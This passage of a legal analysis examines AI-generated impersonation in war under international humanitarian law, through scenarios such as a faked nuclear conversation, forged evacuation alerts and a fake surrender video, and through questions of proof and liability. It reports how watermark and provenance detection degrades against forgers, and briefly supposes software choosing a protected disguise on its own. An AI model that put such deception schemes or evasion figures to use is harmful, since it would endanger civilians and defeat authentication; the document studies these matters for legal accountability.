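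Roger O'Keefe, a law professor who advised the ICC on the question in 2020, described an attack as an act of armed violence. The commentary by Michael Bothe and others expressly excludes propaganda from the term. Under Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, by contrast, a cyber operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage objects. The ICC did not settle the matter in its 2021 judgment on the appeal of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander. Two of the five judges required combat action using armed force. Another, Judge Ibáñez Carranza, asked in her dissent whether death, injury or damage was an intended or foreseeable consequence.

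Brown tests the definition on a Russian deception in eastern Ukraine. Russian forces texted soldiers' families that their sons had been killed in action. When relatives rang the soldiers, the calls gave away the soldiers' positions, which Russian artillery then shelled. Brown thinks the text was probably not an attack, but mentions a minority argument for treating the text and the shelling as one act. Even if they were one act, it is hard to see it as an attack on the parents, since the shells were aimed at soldiers. The parents' anguish matters, if at all, under the duty of constant care.

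A false message may be an attack even though it usually harms people only because they act on it, which seems to distinguish it from a bomb. The ICRC's commentary on AP I reports a general feeling among the drafters that laying a mine is an attack once the mine directly endangers someone, even if nobody ever steps on it. A forged instruction to walk down a mined road endangers the person who obeys it in much the same way. Brown concedes that the broadest reading of "attack" is probably a proposal for future law. Still, an adviser who expects a message to kill civilians should treat it as an attack, because the Tallinn test already favors that reading.

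### A faked conversation about a nuclear strike

A Völkerrechtsblog post describes a hypothetical deepfake, made by State A, in which State B's president and military commander discuss an imminent nuclear attack on State C's capital. State A spreads the video on social media, mainly to cause panic among civilians in both countries. The post concludes that the video would be lawful under current law and would not count as an attack, because it would not foreseeably injure anyone.

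That conclusion is too generous to State A. People who believe a warhead is coming will drive too fast and crush each other at railway stations. State C's leaders may also believe the video and strike State B first. An adviser can hardly call injuries unforeseeable when the video is meant to make two populations panic.

The ban on terror may also apply even if the video is not an attack, because it covers threats of violence. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted the ban when it tried Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Brown recounts that the trial judges defined terror as "extreme fear" and said that a credible, well-publicised threat to use massively destructive weapons would most probably cause it.

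State A's best defence is that it only spread a false report of somebody else's plans and did not threaten anyone itself. Brown looks for guidance in domestic criminal law, including the English offence of threatening to kill, which requires the person making the threat to intend the victim to fear it will be carried out. A bluff can therefore be a threat, but this does not settle whether one state can make a threat in another's name. The ban should cover such threats, because the residents of the capital feel the same fear whoever wrote the script. State A also imitated the president's voice because a nuclear threat is more credible coming from him.

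Even if State A says it wanted to clog State B's highways, the panic is hard to call a side effect, because it is what clogs them. State A would therefore struggle to rely on the Galić judges' exclusion of terror that is merely incidental to an otherwise lawful act with another primary aim.

The ban can apply even if nobody dies. The appeals judges in Galić's case held that prosecutors need not prove the population was actually terrorised. In the later case of Dragomir Milošević, who succeeded Galić at Sarajevo, the tribunal looked for grave consequences, but Brown reads the judgment as accepting extreme fear as such a consequence, even without physical injury.

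### The false epidemic

Rule 98 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the ban on terror to cyber operations. Its commentary, which Völkerrechtsblog quotes, discusses a tweet that falsely reports the rapid spread of a deadly, highly contagious disease. Even if the sender wants to cause panic, the tweet is neither an attack nor a threat of one, so it does not violate Article 51(2).

This is a sound reading of the text, since an outbreak of disease is not an act of violence and the tweet does not say that anyone caused it. But a small change in the wording could reverse the result. A tweet saying "the enemy is about to release a disease" would describe a threat of violence, and Jensen and Crockett's article for the Lieber Institute includes false warnings of an imminent biological attack among the deepfakes that might cause terror.

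The other rules also still apply alongside Rule 98. Suppose State A uses an AI clone of State B's health minister to blame foreign aid workers for an outbreak. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha write that a party fails to respect humanitarian operations if it spreads information that may be expected to lead to violence against them. Once the parties have agreed to a relief operation, they must also allow and facilitate it, subject to their right of control. IHL does not protect aid organisations from honest criticism, so State A could publicise a real misuse of funds.

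If the fake minister merely tells people to stay away from hospitals, the main question is whether the message breaches the duty of constant care. A man with chest pains who stays at home may die, even though nobody has threatened him. The duty covers "military operations", and lawyers disagree about whether a message can be one. The ICRC's 1987 commentary gives a narrow definition, limited to operations that use violence, and a very broad one that includes all acts of armed forces related to hostilities. Brown prefers a middle definition, which covers operations likely to cause civilian casualties or damage to civilian objects. That would exclude most propaganda but could include the fake minister's advice.

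In Nasu's view, the duty of constant care applies whenever an army uses a deepfake as part of a military operation. If State A sends the false health advice to keep residents indoors while its troops enter a city, the message is plainly part of the assault. A general campaign to discredit State B's government is easier to separate from the fighting.

Constant care protects civilians only weakly, even where it applies. Nasu, citing the US Department of Defense's manual, calls it an obligation of due diligence. Commanders must consider the possible harm to civilians and take feasible steps to reduce it, but they may still go ahead. State A might, for example, drop the advice about hospitals and tell people only to avoid crowds.

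### A false evacuation order

Jensen and Crockett think that Redland, the attacker in their fake surrender scenario, may have breached its duty to take constant care to spare civilians, because the false news drew them out of shelter before an assault. An attacker who forges an evacuation order draws civilians out deliberately.

Suppose State A clones the voice of State B's civil defence chief and sends an alert telling a city of 200,000 people to leave by the northern road before dawn. State A wants the traffic to delay State B's reserves, and the road passes a battery that State A has been shelling all week.

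Under the Tallinn test, the alert is an attack if State A expects it to cause deaths on the road. No military advantage can then justify it, because it is aimed at civilians. Under the narrower reading, only the shelling is an attack, but State A must still count the evacuees when deciding whether to fire and cannot treat their presence as unforeseen.

A simpler objection does not depend on the meaning of "attack". Article 51(7) of AP I forbids a party to use civilians' movements to shield places from military operations or to impede such operations. Filling a road with families to delay enemy reserves clearly violates this rule, so the plan is unlawful even if every family arrives safely.

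If State A instead wants to empty the city, the law on terror and displacement becomes more important. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha warn that false air-raid alarms could be unlawful if they are meant to keep residents in a state of terror or to displace them. The UK Ministry of Defence's manual says that the ban on terror does not cover fear caused by genuine warnings of attacks on military objectives. That exclusion does not apply to a forged warning of an attack that nobody plans.

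A forged order is easiest to defend when it moves people out of danger. For example, State A is about to bomb a fuel depot and residents have ignored its warnings, so it uses the mayor's cloned voice to clear the surrounding streets. This may well save lives, and the duty of constant care does not obviously forbid it. But residents who discover the trick will be slower to obey the real mayor. They may also doubt State A's later warnings, and AP I generally requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians.

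An adviser should work out the likely effects of such messages and put them in writing before anyone approves the operation.

| Message | What the adviser must foresee | What to record before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conversation | Injuries as people flee, and a military response by State C | The primary purpose, the intended audience and the reasons for rejecting less frightening messages. If the aim is panic, the adviser should reject the plan. |
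| False epidemic | Missed medical treatment, and violence against health or aid workers | The link to a military operation, the medical advice received, and when and how to correct the message |
| Evacuation order | Shelling, mines and accidents on the route, people who cannot travel, and distrust of later alerts | The route and planned strikes near it, the expected number of evacuees, the reason for moving them, and who can stop the operation |

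### How many people will believe it?

The answer affects how much harm an adviser should expect, but there is little evidence from wars. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions in Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. Mohamed collected the most-liked replies to posts on X, labelled each reply by whether its writer trusted the post, and coded the reasons for distrust.

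In March 2024, the presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief appeared to tell soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports found that AI had generated the recording. Of 106 replies, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. Suspicion of AI made up only 10.3% of the coded reasons for distrust, while distrust of the source made up 37%. Another 16.4% of the reasons came from people who accepted the recording but rejected Gould's account of it, so more people believed the fake voice than the 9.4% suggests.

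Mohamed also looked at the opposite deception, in which authentic recordings are called fake. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an embarrassing recording of himself as AI-generated, although it was authentic. Of 105 replies, 91.4% expressed distrust of his claim and 1.9% expressed belief in it. A rumour that the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti had died was more successful. Army supporters claimed that later footage of him was fake. In a Beam Reports survey that Mohamed cites, 47.4% of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour either distrusted it or were unsure.

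Popular replies on X are a poor sample of a population, and people may not write what they believe. Neither post asked readers to act urgently, as an evacuation order does. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the public will spot a fake. An evacuation order can also be dangerous even if only a minority obeys it. If one in ten residents of State B's city believed the alert, 20,000 people would be on the northern road.

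Fakes can also make people doubt real warnings. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes the Israeli evacuation notices that Iranians received in June 2025. Some were vague or inaccurate, and others came at night during a communications blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated at the same time, and people struggled to tell whether a warning was real. AI was only one cause, since many Iranians already distrusted both governments after years of official lies. But a planner who adds a forged alert in such conditions can foresee that some people will ignore the next real one.

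People can also turn this doubt against victims. Alimardani and Rigot report that US strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities said that around 170 people died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed it was authentic. This case supports Nasu's view that the law leaves a large gap, because IHL has no general rule against calling a genuine photograph fake, even when doing so hurts the bereaved.

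### Calls from false officials

Deceived civilians can also be used as a weapon. In *Fraudfare*, Mykhailov (2026) gives that name to scam campaigns used as a means of war. His figures come from *Kyiv Calling* (2026), a report by GI-TOC, a Geneva-based group that studies organised crime. A Russian official estimated in February 2024 that Russia was receiving 8 million scam calls a day, mostly from Ukraine, compared with about 300,000 a month before the 2022 invasion. GI-TOC cautions that Moscow has an interest in exaggerating the threat. It also cites a media report, based on sources in Ukraine's cyber police, that calls to Russia never exceeded 10–15% of the total in 2022 and 2023.

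According to GI-TOC, the callers often impersonated staff of Russia's Interior Ministry and its largest bank, Sberbank. In one week in mid-2023, arsonists targeted military enlistment offices in Russia more than 30 times. Phone scammers had manipulated many of the arsonists, some of whom thought that the FSB, Russia's security service, had recruited them for a special operation. Many Russians blamed Ukrainian scammers, but GI-TOC notes that nobody has produced concrete evidence. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a bombing that killed three people, including the bomber, who was apparently following a phone scammer's orders. Its author thinks Ukrainian agents were very likely involved in such attacks.

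Ukraine accuses Russia of the same method. Its security service, the SSU (2026), says Russian operatives phone Ukrainians while posing as SSU officers or police. They send forged summonses and offer to drop invented criminal cases if the victim sets fire to an army vehicle. The SSU says it and the police uncovered dozens of such attempts in 2026.

Human callers can do all this without AI, though GI-TOC lists deepfakes among the services on sale to people who want to start a call centre. With or without AI, a fake FSB officer who recruits an arsonist does not commit perfidy, because he deceives only a civilian. But if the caller works for a party to the conflict, the fire or explosion is that party's attack. An enlistment office may be a lawful target, but the party must still consider nearby civilians, who may include the person the caller recruited if he does not know he is carrying a bomb.

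Most of the callers only steal money, and the evidence that a state directs them is weak. In August 2026, SC Media's *Ukraine shuts down 94 fraudulent call centers in nationwide crackdown* (2026) reported that the operators had posed as bank officials, brokers and law enforcement. Some of the centres targeted people in the European Union, which suggests that the motive was money. Sukhov's *The strange rise of Ukraine's multibillion-dollar fraud industry* (2026) reports that investigators are also looking into allegations that senior prosecutors, police and security officials ran a protection racket for call centres. An official who takes a bribe to ignore a call centre is not directing it, so these allegations would not by themselves make the callers agents of the state. Antoniuk's *Ukraine moves to crack down on scam call centers after corruption scandal* (2026) reports that in September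 parliament approved prison terms of seven to 12 years for running or working in such centres.

The ban on terror fits another set of calls better. Euromaidan Press' *Russia faked Ukrainian phone numbers to threaten Hungarians in Ukraine* (March 2026) reported Kyiv's accusation that Russian callers had posed as Ukrainian police and nationalist groups, told ethnic Hungarians to leave the country, and threatened them with violence. As in the nuclear example, the threat was made in someone else's name, but here the callers addressed the victims directly. The Tallinn experts thought that frightening a few individuals would not break the ban, so the number of calls and how far word of them spread would matter.

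Kyiv says the calls were meant to help Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, win an election. If Kyiv is right, Russia could answer that its main aim was political. But the exception in the Galić case covers only fear that is incidental to an otherwise lawful act, and threatening civilians with violence to drive them from their homes is not lawful.

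## Proof and responsibility

A force can violate IHL by sending a false message even if no one commits a war crime. Only the more serious violations are war crimes, and a prosecutor must prove every element of the crime against a particular person. Of the four provisions that matter most for impersonation, one is in AP I and three are in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC.

| Provision | Conflict | What the accused must have done | Harm required |
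|---|---|---|---|
| AP I, Article 85(3)(f) | International | Wilfully and perfidiously used the red cross or another recognised protective sign | Death or serious injury |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(vii) | International | Improperly used a white flag, a protective emblem, or the flag, insignia or uniform of the enemy or the UN | Death or serious injury |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(xi) | International | Treacherously killed or wounded people belonging to the hostile nation or army | Death or injury |
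| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(e)(ix) | Non-international | Treacherously killed or wounded a combatant adversary | Death or injury |

The AP I crime is a grave breach, so every state party must search for suspects of any nationality and either try them or hand them over.

The two treachery crimes have almost the same elements. For a civil war, as Corn sets them out, the prosecutor must prove that the accused:

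- invited one or more combatant adversaries to believe that IHL protected them or obliged them to protect others;
- intended to betray that belief;
- killed or injured such a person, who belonged to the other side;
- made use of the belief in doing so;
- acted in the context of the armed conflict and in association with it.

In an international conflict, the first element of the ICC crime refers to "one or more persons". Case Matrix Network reads that crime as covering the perfidious killing of enemy civilians, whereas the civil war version covers only people who take part in the fighting. If an army uses AI to impersonate an ICRC delegate, tells families that a road is a protected humanitarian corridor, and then shells them on it, Article 37 may not apply, because the families are not clearly an "adversary". The ICC crime could still apply, but a prosecutor would probably prefer to charge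 an attack on civilians, because that requires no proof of deception.

Article 8(2)(b)(vii) covers a white flag used to feign a wish to negotiate, an enemy uniform used during an attack, and a red cross used for purposes directly related to the fighting. The accused must have known that the use could cause death or serious injury, and must have known, or should have known, that it was forbidden. For UN signs, the accused must have actually known it was forbidden. The article does not require intent to betray anyone, so if a red cross on a screen counts as an emblem, a fake aid video that gets soldiers killed may be easier to prosecute under it than as treachery. But the article does not cover a deepfaked general who appears in uniform the evening before an attack, even if AP I is read to forbid the video.

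Several impersonations fall under none of the four provisions:

- a false order, sent by voice alone, that leads troops into an ambush;
- a false surrender that leads only to captures, although AP I forbids it;
- a red cross or white flag that someone misuses without causing casualties, as in Operation Jaque;
- a synthetic reporter who only collects information;
- a forged evacuation order that invokes no legal protection, though sending it may be a different war crime.

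### Few trials

Case Matrix Network finds no international case law on either treachery crime. The court that acquitted Skorzeny gave no reasons. *Pius Nwaoga v. The State*, the 1972 Nigerian ruling cited in *Tadić*, is one of the few national precedents. In 2011 American military prosecutors charged Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri with perfidy, among other crimes, over the 2000 bombing of the USS *Cole*. Corn blames the shortage of cases for the uncertainty about how closely the harm must follow from the deception.

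The ICC's prosecutor has shown more interest in digital crimes. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the prosecutor's office issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) explain in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* that the office intends to treat such crimes on an equal basis with those committed by traditional means. The office's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) did not include treacherous killing among its examples of war crimes, but stated that leaving out a crime did not exclude it.

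The ICC's gravity requirement is a bigger obstacle. The court can hear only sufficiently serious cases, which often means serious harm to large numbers of people. Cases such as a deepfake ambush that kills four soldiers will therefore usually fall to national courts. So far, governments have shown little interest in how international criminal law applies in cyberspace. More than 100 states have set out their views on international law in cyberspace, individually or through regional bodies, but Wilmshurst and colleagues found that only Austria's statement refers to international criminal law.

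### Proving a false surrender

In the Azure scenario, Redland attacks after a fake video shows the Blue chief of staff announcing surrender, and the Redland commander boasts about the trick. Without that boast, a prosecutor would have to build the case from records and witnesses.

The prosecutor should start by proving that the video was synthetic. Treachery doesn't require AI, since an actor in make-up could commit the same crime, but the prosecutor must rule out that the real chief made the announcement, by mistake or as a traitor. The chief's testimony, his diary and the headquarters message log may settle this better than any software.

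Investigators then have to find out who made the video and who released it, since these may be different people. A hidden mark in the file might identify the AI generator, and the company that runs it might have account and payment records. Wilmshurst and colleagues recommend that technology companies help with requests for such evidence. But an army that runs its own model keeps those records itself and can delete them. Redland can also blame an ally, a group of volunteer hackers or a Blue faction that wanted to lose the city.

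Reliance is easier to prove if the Blue commander gave the surrender as the reason for the order to stand down. At the ICC, the prosecutor should also show that the soldiers who died had heard the news, because on a literal reading of the elements the victims must have held the false belief themselves. Blue holds most of this evidence and has a motive to blame perfidy for what may have been a careless defence, so a court should give more weight to messages from before the attack than to statements that officers wrote after it.

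The prosecutor must then connect the deception to the deaths. Corn thinks most authorities require a close connection. He cites Michael Bothe and his co-authors, who would not count an ambush as prohibited perfidy if it merely followed a feigned injury, even if the feigning was part of the plan. In Azure the connection is close because the lie let Redland's troops walk up to the men they killed.

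The timing also helps to prove that Redland intended the betrayal, because a short interval between deception and harm makes an innocent explanation less likely. An attack order that predates the video would be even stronger evidence. AI can also leave evidence that a human mimic would not, such as a saved prompt for a convincing announcement of Redland's surrender, or five drafts of the chief's speech.

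Either side could forge this evidence too. The ICC has relied on social media videos before, notably for its 2017 arrest warrant against the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, and has sought corroborating evidence. Its Office of the Prosecutor warned in its draft that someone who manipulates a video, knowing a party will present it to the court, may commit an offence against the administration of justice. Such offences need not meet the gravity requirement.

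### What detection tools can prove

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose a framework for turning the output of technical tools into legal conclusions. It combines signed records of origin (such as C2PA), watermarks (hidden signals that a generator puts in its output), and a cryptographic proof that an approved model made the file. The paper ranks forgers in five tiers by what they can do to a file. The rates in the table are for video, with the tools set to raise a false alarm on about one genuine file in 1,000.

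| Tier | What the forger does | Generated videos that the combined tools still detect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the file untouched | 99.9% |
| 1 | Generates it again with the same model | 99.6% |
| 2 | Compresses, crops or converts it | 89.3% |
| 3 | Passes it through a different model | 74.0% |
| 4 | Uses published attacks to remove the watermark | 37.6% |
| 5 | Steals a key for signing records of origin | Not measured |

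A wartime intelligence service belongs in the last two tiers, where the tools are weakest. Cloned voices could be harder still to detect. One attack rebuilt the sound and compressed it with a very low-bitrate codec, which cut accuracy on audio to 32%. Military radios also compress speech heavily, so they might damage a watermark without anyone trying to remove it.

The paper also sets thresholds for using the results. A commander should be at least 95% confident that a file is authentic before responding to it with physical force in a populated area. The figure is 85% in an uninhabited area and 70% for a reversible response without physical force. For an American court to admit a file, the likelihood ratio should be at least ten, meaning that the technical findings are at least ten times as likely if the file's claimed origin is true as if it is false.

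The detection rates were measured on the paper's own collection of 12,000 generated items. The thresholds are stipulated as "proposed defaults" and appear in neither the law of war nor American evidence law. They concern a commander's decision or the admission of evidence, but to convict, the ICC's judges must be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

#### The Azure video as a worked case

Investigators could apply the paper's detection rates to the Azure video, although the paper does not run its test on a real deception. Suppose they begin with even odds that AI made the video, then find a watermark in it after ordinary compression. The tools detect 89.3% of generated videos after such compression and wrongly flag 0.1% of genuine ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.893 / 0.001, or 893. The probability that AI made the video rises from 50% to about 99.9%.

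If they find no watermark, and Redland had the skill to remove one, the ratio is (1 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.001), or about 0.62, and the probability falls only to 38%. Even this drop assumes that Redland used a model that adds a watermark. If it didn't, the missing watermark is no evidence of whether the video is fake. The absence of a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a video is real, although finding one can be strong evidence of forgery.

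Taken literally, the paper's own scoring formula would reject every file. For court use, it weights the three components at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so a file with perfect results on all three gets a score of 1 − (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90), or 0.748. The paper converts this score into a likelihood ratio by dividing 0.748 by 0.252, which gives about 3, below its threshold of 10.

The formula has another flaw that matters more to a commander, which is that it measures confidence in where a file came from, and a generator's watermark raises the score. The Azure video could therefore score well because the tools had confirmed that AI made it, even though that is a reason to disbelieve it. The text and a table are also inconsistent about whether the system is good enough for using force in populated areas once a file has been compressed.

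An adviser can use the measured rates as a rough guide to how well watermarks survive, but should not adopt the scores or thresholds. The tests did not cover software that looks for flaws in unmarked fakes, or content that simulated medics, civilians or surrendering soldiers.

### From the operator to the state

The ICC can try only natural persons, not states, companies or software. Wilmshurst and colleagues note that a state may separately be responsible under the general rules of international law.

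The operator who made the Azure video is guilty of treachery only if he shared the plan to betray the Blue soldiers' trust. A technician who thought the clip was meant to cover a retreat would not be guilty. The officer who planned the whole operation is a better defendant, because the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime jointly or through someone else, as well as those who order it.

A commander who gave no such order can still be liable for his subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28, he is liable only if he had effective control over them, knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor applies this rule to the commander of a military cyber unit. A commander who reads in a daily report that his team is posing as medics to set up ambushes cannot avoid liability by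 leaving the scripts to his staff.

The rule works less well when software chooses the disguise without being told to, because there may be no subordinate with the necessary intent. The draft policy said only that judges would have to apply the usual principles, including the requirement of a guilty mind. According to comments hosted by the ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise at the court, the draft did too little to explain responsibility for semi-autonomous or opaque systems.

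Under Article 91 of AP I, Redland itself is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. This matters most for violations that are not war crimes, such as a video that misused the red cross but harmed nobody. If volunteers made the video, Blue would first have to prove that Redland controlled them closely enough to be responsible for their actions.

Contractors are harder to prosecute. The ICC cannot try a company that sells voice-cloning software to an army, but it can try the company's employees. Ordinary aiding and abetting requires them to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which is hard to prove against someone who wanted to make a sale. Article 25(3)(d) may suit these cases better, because it covers a person who intentionally contributes to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. The draft policy suggested this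 provision might be especially effective against people who facilitate cyber-enabled crimes. An engineer who tunes the fake chief's voice after reading the attack plan would be at serious legal risk, unlike one who fixed a bug in the same product a year earlier.

### Does an impersonation tool need legal review?

Article 36 of AP I requires a state that develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A voice cloner is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and an army may also use it to dub training films. If every product with such ordinary uses needed a review, the duty would extend to office software.

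"Method of warfare" is a broader term, however, and the treaty's layout suggests that it includes deception. The ban on perfidy comes directly after Article 36, in the section of AP I on "Methods and means of warfare". The Tallinn Manual 2.0 also defines methods of cyber warfare to include the tactics, techniques and procedures by which hostilities are conducted. A state party should therefore review a system that it builds or adopts to impersonate people in combat operations, even if the underlying software is on general sale. A lawyer could object that states mostly use these reviews for things that injure or destroy.

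Reviewers should focus on how the army expects to use the system. Any voice cloner could be used to fake a surrender, just as any rifle could be used to kill a prisoner, but that possibility alone does not make either unlawful. A system that selects its own personas needs closer study, including tests of whether it ever adopts a protected one. Reviewers could also require the system to save its prompts and outputs, which would help both prosecutors and innocent operators. Approval of the system would not establish that any particular script is lawful.

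### Punishing perfidy that fails

If the Blue commander had seen through the video and kept his men under cover, Redland would not have committed prohibited perfidy. Corn argues that this makes no sense, because a soldier who survives a false surrender is as likely to distrust the next surrender as a soldier who watched a friend die in a false one.

Corn also points to a gap in accountability. Combatant immunity prevents captors from trying a prisoner of war under their ordinary criminal law for acts of war that comply with IHL. If a captured fighter's treacherous attack killed nobody, he may face neither a murder charge nor a war crimes charge. Corn fears that the officer who ordered the attack would also escape prosecution.

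Corn would fill the gap by treating attempted perfidy as a crime in its own right, using the general rule on attempts in Article 25(3)(f) of the Rome Statute. The accused must have taken a "substantial step" towards the crime and failed for reasons independent of his intentions. Corn's examples include a soldier disguised as a civilian whose rifle jams as he attacks, and another who turns back because he finds more enemy troops than expected. He would convict both, because only someone who completely and voluntarily gives up his criminal purpose escapes liability.

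One objection to Corn's proposal is that the ICC can already punish these attempts. Corn himself relies on the statute's existing text, and he reports Sean Watts's view that courts would very likely hold people liable for unfinished acts of perfidy. The gap in commanders' liability is also narrower than Corn suggests, because Article 25(3)(b) covers anyone who orders a crime that "in fact occurs or is attempted". His proposal would change more in national systems that do not punish attempted perfidy, and in IHL, since Article 37 does not cover failed attempts.

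A broad crime of attempt could also punish people for how they dress. A shot-down pilot may put on civilian clothes and hide a pistol only to get home. Corn acknowledges this danger and would require the accused to have feigned protected status immediately before an engagement, or close enough for the enemy to observe him. He is less careful when he suggests that a group's habit of perfidy strengthens the case against a captured member. The habit may be useful background, but it is weak evidence of what that member meant to do.

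Corn concedes that prosecutions would be rare. He expects the main benefits to come from public condemnation and from commanders disciplining their own troops. This modest claim is persuasive because an army can punish a soldier for a false surrender that fails without waiting for an international court.

His test of physical closeness does not suit AI impersonation, since the person who sends a false surrender may be hundreds of kilometres from the front. It would be better to ask whether the sender had sent the message and whether troops were ready to exploit it. An unsent draft on a laptop is only preparation. Once Redland has sent the video and its column is moving towards Azure, the attempt has begun, even if the Blue commander doesn't believe the video.

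## Talks between states and proposals for new rules

States have discussed the law on cyber operations at the United Nations for more than twenty years without agreeing on when a faked voice or video becomes perfidy. They have mostly argued about the prior question of how far IHL governs such operations. Meanwhile, scholars have proposed new rules on deepfakes, and the ICRC is developing a digital version of the red cross.

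### The UN working group and its successor

From 2021 to 2025, the main forum was an open-ended working group on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs), in which every UN member state could take part. The group worked by consensus, so a single government could keep a sentence out of its reports.

In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group*, adopted on 11 July 2025, states expressed "serious concern regarding malicious ICT activity" against humanitarian organisations, because it may stop them from doing their work. A hijacked aid app would fit that description. But the passage contains no legal rule, and the report does not mention ruses or perfidy.

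The report's legal section is thin. It reaffirms that international law applies to states' use of ICTs and recalls that IHL and the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction apply in armed conflict. Gooden's *Disinformation and Deepfakes in Conflict* calls this treatment of IHL "tokenistic". States recommended only that they keep discussing the law, publish their national views and help each other build expertise.

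Earlier drafts were more ambitious. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that the text shrank considerably over three revisions and that law was the most divisive subject. One camp wanted to apply existing law, while the other, which included Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela, resisted this and wanted a new binding treaty on cyberspace. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights group, also describes law as arguably the most divisive issue. Digital Watch reports that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed during the final week by how little the draft contained on IHL.

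In 2017, when an earlier group of UN experts failed to agree, Cuba had raised another objection, that applying IHL to cyberspace would make war there look legitimate. The usual answer is that IHL limits fighting without authorising it. A government can therefore block a sentence on perfidy in cyberspace to avoid conceding that IHL governs cyber operations, even if it has no wish to legalise fake surrenders.

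The same dispute has moved to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in New York on 20–24 July 2026. It also works by consensus, which gives every state "a de facto veto" (EU Cyber Direct, *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*). At that session, Russia again stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

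Two smaller thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build expertise, will first meet on 7–11 December 2026. The group on security challenges could discuss AI impersonation, but it has no authority to settle anything. EU Cyber Direct expects the Mechanism's early work to focus on practical matters such as ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure. Outside experts may also struggle to raise the subject, because states blocked 50 of the first 92 organisations that applied to take part, without having to give reasons.

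### What individual states have said

Gooden counts 42 states that have published their own positions on how international law applies to cyber operations. The total rises to more than 100 if it includes states that spoke only through regional bodies. Seven of the 42 address disinformation directly. Costa Rica, Austria, the United States, Germany, New Zealand and Poland discuss it as possible intervention in another state's affairs, such as election interference. Austria, Costa Rica and the Netherlands discuss its effect on human rights. None of the seven deals with disinformation within an armed conflict.

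Under these positions, a deepfake meant to swing a foreign election may be unlawful, but they do not address a deepfake of a general ordering a retreat. Governments' silence on wartime deception is weak evidence that they accept or reject a rule on it, so military manuals remain the best evidence of what states think about false orders and false surrenders.

### The Red Cross conference and the ICRC's initiative

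States agreed on more in Geneva on 31 October 2024, when an international conference adopted a resolution on ICTs by consensus. The conference brings together the parties to the Geneva Conventions, the ICRC and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies every four years. The ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati quote the resolution's main demands. Parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical staff, units and transports, "including with regard to ICT activities". They must also allow and facilitate impartial humanitarian work that relies on ICTs.

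This helps against some impersonations, because an army that sends false instructions in the ICRC's name to turn back a relief convoy is not facilitating humanitarian work. But the resolution does not specify when an impersonation is perfidy and when it is a ruse.

States that were resisting language on IHL in New York did not block this resolution, probably in part because it concerns hospitals and aid, which no government wants to be seen opposing. It also created no new obligations. According to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, many states then proposed adding language from the resolution to the UN working group's final report.

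The resolution also led to talks on ICTs within a wider initiative to strengthen respect for IHL. Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched the initiative with the ICRC in September 2024. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland chair the talks on ICTs, which run from 2025 to 2026 and are open to all interested states. China's role suggests that a government can support IHL in this initiative while opposing references to it at the UN. A state seeking a common reading of Article 37 would therefore have a better chance in these talks than in the Global Mechanism.

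### UN talks on military AI

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including IHL, applies to AI in the military domain. That covers an army's use of voice cloning in battle, but the resolution contains no rule on deception.

States hold separate talks under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A program that imitates a general is not such a weapon, but a drone that has learned to transmit medical codes might be.

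The Global Mechanism's chair also co-chairs a UN dialogue on the governance of AI, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct sees a chance to connect the two subjects but warns that the talks may proceed separately.

### Five gaps and the proposals that fit them

AI impersonation exposes five gaps or uncertainties in the law. The table matches each with the proposal most likely to help.

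| Gap | Example | Proposal that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Perfidy without casualties | Hackers use a false medical identity to wipe an army's servers | Onishi's use of good faith, or a treaty amendment |
| Deceived civilians | A forged alert sends families onto a dangerous road | Verified channels, and manuals that apply the duty of constant care to such messages |
| Bodies without an emblem | Soldiers pose as an invented charity to pass a checkpoint | Stricter military manuals |
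| Signs online | A fake website displays a red cross | The digital emblem, and manuals that treat signs on screens as emblems |
| Deceived machines | False medical codes make an unsupervised weapon hold its fire | Manuals that adopt the functional reading of "confidence" |

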